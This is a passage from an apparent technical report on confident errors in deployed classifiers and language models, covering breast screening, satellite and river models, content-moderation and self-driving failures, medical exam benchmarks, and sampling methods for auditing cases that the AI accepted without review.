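At the Radiological Society of North America's meeting, which ended on 3 December 2026, Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented a framework that tells radiologists when to trust the AI. It has a zone for reliable positive predictions, a zone for reliable negative ones, and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, gives these results:

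| Reading method | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With AI and uncertainty zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of "normal" readings that are right. A value of 66.4% means that a third of the women called normal had cancer, so cancers must have been far more common in the test than in ordinary screening, probably making up about half of all cases. If six women in 1,000 had cancer and specificity was 80%, the same sensitivities would give values of 99.7% for the radiologist alone and 99.96% with the zones. The gain in sensitivity is large, but the figures do not show how many cancers fell into the "reliable negative" zone. Bahl called for larger reader studies and tests in more varied populations.

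### New machines, populations and software

Tests on different machines have been encouraging but limited. In Leibig and colleagues' simulation, decision referral was not significantly less sensitive than a radiologist at any of eight sites or on any of three manufacturers' machines. PRAIM included machines from five manufacturers, but its subgroup results are by age, breast density and screening round, not manufacturer. MASAI used one type of machine and one reading centre, and the Norwegian examinations all came from one Siemens model. The main studies took place in European programmes, and Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the Dutch figures probably wouldn't carry over exactly to other countries.

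In the British study of Google's system, researchers ran the AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the earlier mammograms that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

The Norwegian figures suggest how many more cancers a programme could miss if such a shift went unnoticed. Suppose the programme leaves examinations with scores of 1 to 5 unread, and a new machine causes those that used to get 6 or 7 to get 5 or less. The programme would miss 33 of the 752 cancers instead of 17. A drift monitor would detect this change, because the share of unread examinations would rise from 50% to 70%. But if the new machine lowered only the scores of cancers, that share would barely change, since fewer than one examination in 100 shows a cancer. To detect the shift, the programme would have to read a sample of the low-scoring examinations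 or wait for the interval cancers.

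## Confident errors in deployed classifiers outside medicine

As in medicine, laboratory tests on satellite images and river data show that a confidence threshold misses many errors when the inputs change enough. Evidence from deployed systems is more limited. Companies rarely publish a model's confidence score for a single case, and only overall results are known for the commercial models that the pandemic disrupted. Official investigations and a leaked document describe a few individual failures in more detail.

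### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues tested 15 encoders on damaged satellite and aerial images. On average across the encoders, 9.9% of images had both a wrong prediction above 90% confidence and a change in features larger than the median. The full share of confident errors was at least 9.9%, because this figure leaves out any confident errors in the other half of the images.

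The gain in accuracy from setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions fell to about zero under severe damage and turned slightly negative for the most overconfident encoders. Setting predictions aside helps only if they are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose a model is right on 150 of 1,000 cloudy images, or 15%. If 15 of the 100 least confident predictions are right, the other 900 include 135 right ones, so accuracy stays at 15%. If 25 of the 100 are right, only 125 of the other 900 are, and accuracy falls to 13.9%.

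A classifier's least confident predictions could be the most likely to be right if the most damaged images look like a familiar category. For example, thick cloud might look like snow, so the model labels every thickly clouded field "snow" with 99% confidence. Under thin cloud, part of the field is still visible, and the model labels it "field" with 55% confidence. A confidence threshold would then send the correct "field" labels to a person and accept the wrong "snow" labels.

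The gain undervalues good ranking when a model is nearly always wrong, because even a perfect ranking could raise 15% accuracy only to 150 in 900, or 16.7%. The excess area, the part of the average error rate due to bad ranking, is more informative. If confidence carried no information, the excess area would be −a × ln(a), where a is the model's accuracy. The table compares that value with the measured average. The last two columns are estimates from the average accuracy.

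| Images | Accuracy | Excess area | Excess area with random ranking | Largest possible gain from setting aside 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 | 9.3 points |
| Moderate cloud | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 | 3.8 points |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 | 1.7 points |

By this rough estimate, ranking images by confidence achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over random ranking on undamaged images, half under moderate cloud and 30% under the heaviest cloud. The bigger problem was that the models were wrong on most images, so reviewing 10% of them would still miss most of the errors.

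The negative gains also came from extreme conditions. They occurred for an untrained baseline under cloud and for three satellite-pretrained encoders under simulated sensor noise, which cut average accuracy to 15% at medium strength and 8% at full strength. Real changes may be milder. Performance fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent in EarthShift, a benchmark cited by Lehmann and colleagues that tests models on new places, sensors and dates.

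### A river model with a fallback

An operator can also choose a fallback in advance for unfamiliar inputs. Yu and colleagues tested one by applying their classifier of warm days on the Columbia River, unchanged, to ten other river stations. On the Columbia, a rule based only on confidence had been the lowest-cost policy.

The fallback uses a novelty detector based on Mahalanobis distance. If a day's weather and river readings are further from the training data than those of 95% of training days, the policy raises the estimated chance of error to at least 50%. The study's illustrative costs are 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. On such a day, the expected cost is therefore at least 50 for acting on a "safe" prediction and at least 1.5 for acting on a "too warm" one. Both are more than the cost of a review, so a person checks the day however confident the classifier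 is.

At the new stations, the classifier was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days. Yu and colleagues report that Chow's rule, applied to the classifier's confidence, sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days to review. Even if every day sent to review had been an error, the system would have acted on a wrong prediction on at least 47% of days at the worst station (82.8% − 35.6%). This classifier was an ensemble of decision trees using weather and flow measurements, so confident errors under shift are not limited to image networks.

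The novelty detector flagged every day at all ten stations, so the fallback meant reviewing every day, at a cost of 1 per day. With perfect reviewers, this policy had the lowest cost at eight stations. A learning-to-defer method had a lower cost at the other two, on the Clearwater and Snake rivers.

The costs and error rates explain much of this success. The classifier was wrong on at least 33.6% of days at every station, and a false alarm, the less costly kind of error, costs 3. Acting on every prediction would therefore cost at least 0.336 × 3 = 1.01 per day, which is more than the cost of reviewing every prediction.

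Reviewers who make mistakes change the result. If they are right 95% of the time and half of the days are warm, reviewing everything costs

1 + 0.05 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 3) = 3.6 per day

The detector flagged the river as different but could not identify the days the classifier would get wrong. To test this, Yu and colleagues made each policy review a fixed share of days. With half of the days reviewed and reviewers who were right 95% of the time, the average cost was 1.773 for the policy with the fallback, 1.778 for Chow's rule and 1.865 for no review. With reviewers who were right 80% of the time, some other policy always did better than both the fallback and Chow's rule.

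On the original river, the detector flagged between 1.2% and 16.6% of days, depending on how strict the researchers made it, and the fallback raised the learned policy's daily cost only from 0.565 to 0.593. Yu and colleagues conclude that a system that sends everything to review at a new site needs calibration on local data before long-term use. The reviewers were simulated, so the study does not show how well people would do on unfamiliar rivers.

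### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. The company was using classifiers to find live videos that probably showed suicide or violence and move them up its reviewers' queue. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Facebook vice president Rosen (2019) wrote that this video did not trigger the detection systems.

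Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes an internal Facebook document from June 2019, which says the classifier gave the stream a relatively low score for graphic violence. As in breast screening, a low score amounts to confidence that nothing is wrong. But neither account gives the score or the threshold, so the score could have been just below the threshold or far below it.

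The classifier did not alert any reviewers, and no user reported the video during the 17-minute broadcast. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook gave faster review to recently ended live videos only if a user reported them for suicide, and this user gave a different reason. According to Rosen, Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, after people had viewed it about 4,000 times.

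Facebook had a category for graphic violence, so the Christchurch video was a new form of a known category. Rosen explained that training a classifier takes many thousands of examples, while events like this are rare. The camera angle was also unusual. Fortune's *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting* (2019) reports that Neil Potts, a Facebook policy director, blamed the gunman's head-mounted camera when British lawmakers questioned him. NDTV's *Facebook Says First-Person Christchurch Video Foiled AI System* quotes Potts as calling the footage "a type of video we had not seen before".

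A lower threshold might have caught the video, but Rosen warned that such footage could be hard to distinguish from harmless videos that look similar. If the system flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, reviewers could miss real emergencies. The same problem of rare cases and false alarms limits novelty detectors in hospitals.

Facebook responded by training its systems on police body-camera footage, recreational and simulated shootings, and military videos. Gizmodo reports that the time needed to flag a live-streamed shooting fell from five minutes to about 12 seconds. That figure doesn't measure false alarms or how well the systems detect violence filmed in some other unfamiliar way. Gizmodo also lists later violent streams that the systems missed.

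### An appeal decided by classifier scores

Meta, Facebook's parent company, made the opposite kind of error in November 2023, when its automated systems removed an Instagram video under its rules on violent and graphic content. The video appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024) is the ruling on the case by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

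Meta's system automatically rejected the user's appeal because, according to the Oversight Board, its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. But the rules allowed such videos behind a warning screen, for adults only. Meta restored the video after the user took the case to the Board.

This is the clearest confident error among the cases from real use described here, although the exact score is not public. JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts about* (2023) quotes the Board as noting that both the removal and the rejected appeal relied on a classifier score without human review. Such an appeal is a poor safeguard against confident errors, because whatever made the first score too high can also inflate the second.

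After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta also lowered the confidence threshold for automatic action on content about the conflict, and by 11 December it had not restored the earlier levels. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* quotes the Oversight Board as finding that this made Meta less likely to leave up rule-breaking content. The change also led to more wrongful removals.

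If a perfectly calibrated classifier's threshold for automatic removal falls from 95% to 80%, the additional removals have confidences between those values, so between 5% and 20% of them are wrong. If the hospital video's score was between Meta's old and new thresholds, the system would not have removed it automatically before the war.

### Automated vehicles and the people who supervise them

Crash investigators' detailed timelines of the automated-driving cases below show more about whether a person received a warning than about how confident the software was. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

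The timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the software's labels and predicted paths but no confidence values. The software first labelled the pedestrian a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between those labels several times before changing to bicycle. It labelled her unknown again 1.5 seconds before the impact. After each change, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted that she would stay where she was.

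The repeated changes suggest uncertainty, so this was probably not a confident error in the usual sense. The system failed to respond to that uncertainty with caution. The software had a label for unknown objects, much like the "none of these" class proposed for image classifiers, but it treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber, concerned about false alarms, had programmed it to withhold both braking and any alert to the operator for one second in such situations. That left about 0.2 seconds for a warning. The operator had been watching a television show on a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

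Tesla's Full Self-Driving software has a separate detector meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It found that the software had not detected common conditions that impaired its view, or had not warned the driver until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detector might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

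The software's confidence in these crashes is not yet known. In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how the software recognises an obscured view, giving confidence scores and sensor monitoring as examples of possible methods.

A request for human help can also fail. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past it. There was no crash.

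## Language models that state their own confidence

Language models now do work that organisations once gave to narrow classifiers, such as reading medical reports, sorting insurance claims and describing scans. A hospital can route their answers by confidence in the usual way, but a language model can phrase an answer in many ways, so there is no single obvious number to use as its confidence. Engineers use the probabilities the model assigns to each word or word fragment as it produces the answer, the confidence it states in its reply, or the agreement among repeated answers.

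### Three sources of a confidence score

**Word probabilities** come from the softmax function, which here divides 100% among all the words or word fragments that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, engineers can take the probability of each option's number and rescale them to add up to 100%. Suppose option 1 gets 60%, the other options together get 6% and unrelated words get 34%. After rescaling, the confidence in option 1 is 60/66, or 91%. The score measures only how probable the model makes one option compared with the others, so it can be high even when the model has learned something false or none of the options is right.

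If the model writes out its reasoning first, the score also depends on that reasoning. After ten sentences that argue for pneumonia, "pneumonia" is almost certain to come next, even if the model misread the scan in the first sentence. Long answers can score low even when they are right, because the probabilities of their words are multiplied together. Twenty words with a probability of 95% each have a combined probability of only 36%.

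**Stated confidence** is a number in the model's reply, such as "90% sure". The model generates it the same way as the rest of the text, and it need not match the model's word probabilities or its actual accuracy.

**Agreement** measures how stable an answer is. Engineers ask the same question perhaps 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and compare the answers. One common score is

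confidence = 1 − (entropy of the answers / highest possible entropy)

With four options, 20 identical answers give a confidence of 100%, a 19-to-1 split gives 86%, and an 18-to-2 split gives 77%. A model that has learned a wrong fact may repeat it all 20 times and get a confidence of 100%.

### Word probabilities on the Spanish residency exam

Doctors in Spain compete for specialist training posts through a national multiple-choice exam, the MIR. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, all small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, on 1,552 of the exam's questions. The measure of confidence was the rescaled probability of the option the model chose.

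The table shows what would happen if a person reviewed the least confident 10% of answers, about 155 questions. The error counts are estimates from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Errors sent to review | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.8% | 99% | 95 | 281 (75%) |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.5% | 94% | 98 | 313 (76%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 97% | 86 | 293 (77%) |
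| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 91% | 108 | 480 (82%) |

Confidence was informative, since a random 155 of Gemma's answers would have included about 38 errors instead of 95, but a fifth of the accepted answers would still have been wrong. A fixed threshold of 90% would not have helped much. Gemma's average confidence was 98.8%, so at most about 12% of its answers can have had a confidence below 90%. Even if all of those were wrong, about half of its errors would have been above the threshold.

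MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, was less overconfident than Gemma but also 2.3 percentage points less accurate. Its error-detection AUC was practically the same, at about 0.80.

The exam gives 3 points for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for a blank. By the same reasoning as Chow's rule, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 25%. Even the tenth of answers in which each model was least confident were right at least 30% of the time, so leaving questions blank never raised a model's score under the policy the researchers tested.

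### Agreement among repeated answers

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested agreement on 200 written radiology questions using 34 models, mostly open models from families such as Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if acted on. Choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.

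When the models received only the question, their average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. The next table shows how the errors changed when the models also received reference material. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of all questions, averaged over the 34 models.

| Material supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk errors with confidence of 80% or more | Share of high-risk errors |
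|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 67% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 57% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 78% |
| Doctor's explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 66% |
| Doctor's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 62% |

In every row, more than half of the high-risk errors were at or above 80% confidence. The doctors' explanations cut such errors by four-fifths, but the doctors wrote them knowing the right answers, which a hospital would not have for a new case. The models were more accurate with the report from a multi-step search than with a single search, but confident high-risk errors rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. Every model received the same report, so a misleading report could push all 20 repeated answers towards the same mistake.

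Taking the majority vote of repeated answers changed little. When eight of the models received no reference material, it raised their accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and cut high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Wind and colleagues combined Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1 by majority vote. Without reference material, the vote was wrong on 29 of the 200 questions, and on 14 of those all three models chose the same wrong option. With text from a single search, the vote was wrong on 26 questions, but the unanimous errors rose to 18. A hospital whose staff reviewed only the answers on which the models disagreed would therefore have accepted more errors after adding the search, even though the vote became more accurate.

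*ClinEdge* (2026) reports the same problem in leading commercial models. On 32 real, deliberately difficult cases, mostly involving bones and muscles, all the systems tested were confidently wrong on a third, and they failed in the same way. The cases are too few and too hard to estimate the error rate in everyday use, but they suggest that a second vendor's model is a poor check on the first.

### RadLE 2.0: stated confidence on radiology cases

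Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues introduced the first version in September 2025 in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. It measured accuracy on 50 cases. Their November update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported accuracies of 30% for GPT-5, the best earlier model, 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

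The second version, from July 2026, has 200 cases and also tests whether models leave a diagnosis to a person when they should. Each of 16 models either gave a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know". Suvrankar Datta, who leads the project, told ReachMD that a right answer earns points in proportion to the stated confidence and a wrong answer loses the same number. "I don't know" scores 0.

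According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, close to the radiologists, but it scored lower than Fable 5, so it must have lost more points on wrong answers or stated less confidence on right ones. Several leading commercial models made many highly confident misdiagnoses. Open models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The lab found that several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more cases.

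The total score does not show how many confident errors a model made. Each case is worth up to 10 points, so a model could score about 760 by answering 138 cases correctly and 62 incorrectly, all at full confidence. Another model could get the same score with no confident errors by answering 76 cases correctly at full confidence and declining the other 124.

The scoring also gives little reason to use the middle of the confidence scale. For a diagnosis with a probability p of being right, stating a confidence of c earns an average of

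p × c − (1 − p) × c = c × (2p − 1)

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a confidence of 4 scores an average of 0.8 on Datta's scale and a confidence of 2 scores 0.4. To maximise its score, a model should therefore state full confidence whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, and decline to answer otherwise. This 50% threshold is stricter than the Spanish exam's 25%, but far more lenient than the X-ray service's 90%. A model could do well on RadLE 2.0 and still make too many confident errors for a hospital to use its answers without checking them.

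### Deferring uncertain reports to people

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that reads written reports of spinal MRI scans and checks for three kinds of narrowing at each of six levels of the lower spine. It sends the cases with a probability closest to 50% to a person and decides the rest itself.

They compared the language model's stated probability with one computed from its internal state, the 5,120 numbers in its last hidden layer, averaged over the words of its answer. A small second network, trained on labelled reports, converted these numbers into a probability. Rabanser and Papernot had used a similar second network to find errors in image classifiers. The language model was a 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, which the researchers tuned on answers from a larger version, leaving out answers that contradicted the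 correct label. The last column shows accuracy among the cases the system kept, averaged over all deferral rates.

| Source of probability | Calibration error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, before tuning | 0.26 | 89.7% |
| Internal state, before tuning | 0.03 | 99.5% |
| Stated, after tuning | 0.27 | 98.8% |
| Internal state, after tuning | 0.01 | 99.7% |

About 95% of the correct labels were "absent", so a program that always gave that answer would be about 95% accurate on average. The untuned model's stated probabilities did worse than that. Its internal state contained much better information about the same reports, but a hospital can use that information only if it has access to the model's inner workings and enough labelled cases to train the second network.

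In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists reviewed the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. If a participant disagreed with the model, they saw its probability and its main reasons for and against the diagnosis, and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate. But they saw nothing when they agreed with the model, so any mistake they shared with it went uncorrected. The reports all came from one collection, so the results do not show how well the system would handle another hospital's reports.

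### Unfamiliar patients and changed formats

New questions can still have familiar subjects and a familiar format, as they did in the most recent Spanish exam. That exam took place in January 2026, after all four models had come out, and their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as on older exams.

There is less evidence on unfamiliar subjects. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave fluent recommendations for patients whose circumstances were absent from the models' training, and stated the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case. Lange was describing what the team noticed during testing and did not give an error rate.

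Changing the answer format can make a confidence threshold unreliable. When Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked Gemma for a one-sentence reason for each option instead of only the option's number, its accuracy on the same 108 questions fell from 77% to 62%. A hospital that had set its threshold using short answers would have to test it again before asking for explanations.

The same study tested the effect of swapping or removing the image. Gemma answered 67.8% of 171 questions correctly with the correct clinical image, 67.3% with an image from another question and 69.6% with no image, so the text alone was often enough. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) also classes some of the systems it tested as ignoring the image. If a model answers mainly from the text, an unfamiliar scan may have little effect on its confidence.

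### Training models to abstain

Developers can train a model to decline with the same kind of scoring as these exams. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 points and "I don't know" earns 0, declining has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 90%. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers this way. The penalty determines how cautious the model should be, but the model also needs some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong.

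Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest in RadLE 2.0 on an index of how well models hand cases to a person. The index combines the reliability of a model's answers, the share of cases it handles and its success in handing over uncertain ones. The Decoder reports that Meta had nearly halved the model's rate of false answers, mainly because the model declined to answer more often. A model can lower this rate through better judgement or simply by answering less. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If it instead declines a random half, it makes about 100 errors, but about 20% of its answers are still wrong. Muse Spark's score on the index suggests that its refusals were better than random.

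Tuning can also improve the ranking. In the spinal study, it raised the average accuracy of deferral by stated probability from 89.7% to 98.8% but hardly changed the calibration error. Part of the gain in deferral accuracy came from more accurate answers.

### Confident errors in stronger models

With a fixed confidence threshold, stronger models tend to make fewer confident errors in total, but a larger share of their remaining errors are confident. In the radiology tests, confidence in wrong answers was about 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of model accuracy. The eight models that Wind and colleagues chose for majority voting were more accurate than the full group of 34 (80.0% against 73.5%, without reference material). The eight made high-risk errors with at least 80% confidence on 6.9% of questions, compared with 8.0% for the full group, but such errors made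 up 76% of their high-risk errors, compared with 67% for the full group. The comparison is rough because the eight are also part of the 34 and their answers came from a vote.

This pattern makes review less productive. Suppose a better model makes 10 errors per hundred cases instead of 20, but the share of errors with confidence above the review threshold rises from 60% to 80%. Confident errors fall from 12 to 8, while errors that reach a reviewer fall from 8 to 2.

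A fixed review budget can give a different result. When a person reviews the least confident 10% of answers on the Spanish exam, fewer errors go unreviewed for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one (293 against 480), and they make up a smaller share of the model's errors (77% against 82%). This is partly because the 155 reviews could catch at most about a quarter of the smaller model's 588 errors.

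Newer models do not always make fewer false statements. The Decoder reports that Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but gives false answers significantly more often because it is more confident in them.

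## Finding confident errors by checking accepted cases

To find out how often a model makes confident errors, people have to check some of the accepted cases, because routine reviewers label only cases below the threshold. In the scanner example, the error rate among accepted cases rose from 0.67% to 3.3%, while the rate in the review queue stayed at 14%.

### Why reviewed cases are a biased sample

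Labels are called selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the labeled cases estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of outcome Y for a case with features X that somebody decided to examine, rather than P(Y | X), the chance of Y for any case with those features.

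Confidence-based routing is an extreme version, because it produces no labels above the threshold. If the hospital retrains its model on reviewed X-rays, the new training data will include many ambiguous shadows but no examples of an unseen disease that the model confidently labels as pneumonia. Treating the accepted predictions as correct labels would be worse, since the model would train on its own mistakes.

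Labels can be even more misleading when people choose which cases to label using information that the model lacks. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs) to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test and choose whom to test partly based on symptoms and blood results. Some forms of the syndrome leave the ECG normal.

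Suppose 10% of all patients have a form of the disease that doesn't show on the ECG. Among patients with normal ECGs, symptoms lead doctors to test 90% of those who have this form and 10% of the others. Half of the tested patients with normal ECGs then have the disease, compared with about 1% of the untested ones. Suppose also that 40% of patients with abnormal ECGs have some form of the disease, and that doctors test 90% of these patients whatever their symptoms. A model trained on tested patients would rank a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one, although the reverse is true for untested patients.

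Schubert and colleagues found signs of this reversal in real data. Their three models, trained on tested patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass, had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 on such patients. Among untested patients, the same models had AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48 for predicting major cardiac events within 30 days, which is worse than guessing. The outcomes differ because untested patients have no confirmed diagnosis, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the bias. But models trained on forms of the disease that show on an ECG had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for the same events in untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.31.

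Some monitoring proposals would check the same kind of cases that confidence-based review already checks. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests labelling the cases on which a model is most uncertain, since models often perform worst on them. This finds many errors per label, but few confident ones.

### Random checks and their sample size

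The direct remedy is for a radiologist to read a random sample of the accepted X-rays. If a share p of accepted predictions is wrong, the chance that n checks include at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.67% of accepted cases are wrong, checking 448 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The service could do these checks in half a day with its full review budget, or in a week at 64 a day.

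Those 448 checks would contain three errors on average, too few for a precise estimate. A sample with three errors is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 2%. Estimating the rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 6,400 checks. But the smaller sample can still reveal a large change. After the new scanner arrived, 448 checks would contain about 15 errors, and the chance of finding that many at the old rate is less than one in a million.

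A very small sample can be falsely reassuring. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a check of a language model's decisions about data from clinical trial documents. Reviewers confirmed 35 of the 40 least confident decisions and all 24 decisions randomly selected from the rest. Even if nearly 12% of the rest were wrong, a random sample of 24 would contain no errors one time in 20.

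Random checks are also weak at finding problems in small groups. Suppose 1% of accepted cases come from a new group of patients, and the model is wrong on half of them. The 448 checks would include four or five of these patients and about two of their errors, plus about three ordinary errors. Five errors instead of three would not look unusual, so a reviewer would have to notice that two of the patients the model got wrong had something in common. The sample also has an 11% chance of containing none of the new group's errors.

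### Checking some groups more often

Stratified sampling divides the accepted cases into groups, such as hospital sites, patient types or ranges of a novelty score, and checks some groups at a higher rate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a novelty detector flags 492 of the 9,000 accepted cases, including 46 of the 90 new patients. The service splits its 448 checks equally between flagged and unflagged cases.

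| | Accepted cases | Errors | Checks | Errors found | Weight per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 492 | 26 | 224 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Not flagged | 8,508 | 78 | 224 | 2 | 38 |
| All | 9,000 | 104 | 448 | 14 | – |

The service finds about 14 errors instead of five, and most of them come from the new group. But 14 errors in 448 checks is 3.1%, while the true error rate is 1.2%. To correct for this, the service counts each error as one divided by its chance of being checked. A flagged case had a 224 in 492 chance, so each error found there counts as 2.2 errors. An error among the unflagged cases counts as 38. The weighted total is correct on average for any division of checks that gives every accepted case some chance of selection.

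The equal split makes the overall estimate less precise, because each error found among the checked unflagged cases adds 38 to the estimated total. The estimate would typically be off by about 54 errors, compared with 45 for a simple random sample. The most precise estimate of the overall rate would come from Neyman allocation, which gives each group checks in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. The service would then send only about 53 of the 448 checks to flagged cases. A hospital therefore has to weigh finding new problems against measuring the total precisely.

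*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) shows why the weights matter. To audit a system that matches patients to clinical trials, it sampled 32 patient–trial pairs, eight from each of four groups defined by whether each of two matching systems agreed with a reference answer. Both systems agreed with the reference on 82.1% of all pairs but only a quarter of the sampled ones. According to the paper, the audit does not estimate overall agreement.

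An operator who doesn't know where the errors are can start with a small pilot sample. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which audits records labelled by a language model, a pilot of 350 records suggested that 91% of the bias from labelling errors came from cases the model had missed. The method therefore prioritized unflagged records for the next checks. Pilot estimates can be far off. In a simulation where misses caused 12% of the bias, the estimated share was 45% after 400 checks and 21% after 1,500.

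The sampling plan also has to change when the mix of patients changes. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month, even after women have become 90% of its patients. If the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the error rate in the checked cases is still 9.2%, but the true rate has risen to 18.8%. Staff could use a drift monitor to decide when to update the plan.

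### Using the checks to move the threshold

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines random checks with confidence-based routing. To keep the share of all errors that escape review close to a target α, a person reviews every case below the confidence threshold and a random share γ of those above it. At the X-ray service, 60 of 200 errors escape review, or 30%.

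After each error that a reviewer finds, the algorithm changes the threshold by

η × (1 − π − α) / π

where η sets the size of the steps and π is the chance that the case would be reviewed. This chance is 1 below the threshold and γ above it.

Suppose the target is 10% and γ is 5%. Each error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.1η, while each error found above it raises it by 17η. The second step is larger because each error found in a 5% sample represents about 20 errors, of which 19 escaped review. On an ordinary day, the service would find 140 errors below the threshold and about three above it, for a net change of 3 × 17η − 140 × 0.1η = 37η. With η = 0.001, the threshold would rise from 90% to about 93.7%.

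Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape review differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / expected number of errors

The proof requires no assumptions about the cases or the quality of the confidence scores, so the guarantee still holds under distribution shift. But it can take a long time to become useful. In the example, the limit is 17 percentage points after a month and 1.4 points after a year. A more complex version also keeps the number of reviews close to the minimum. Halving its shortfall takes about eight times as many cases, and no method can improve on that rate in general, because errors are found only when somebody checks the cases.

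The tests used harmful requests to language models, interview transcripts, news articles and photographs. The share of errors that escaped review was generally close to the target, though slightly above it in some tests. The methods needed fewer reviews than random auditing. The theory assumes that reviewers are always right.

### Paying people to find confident errors

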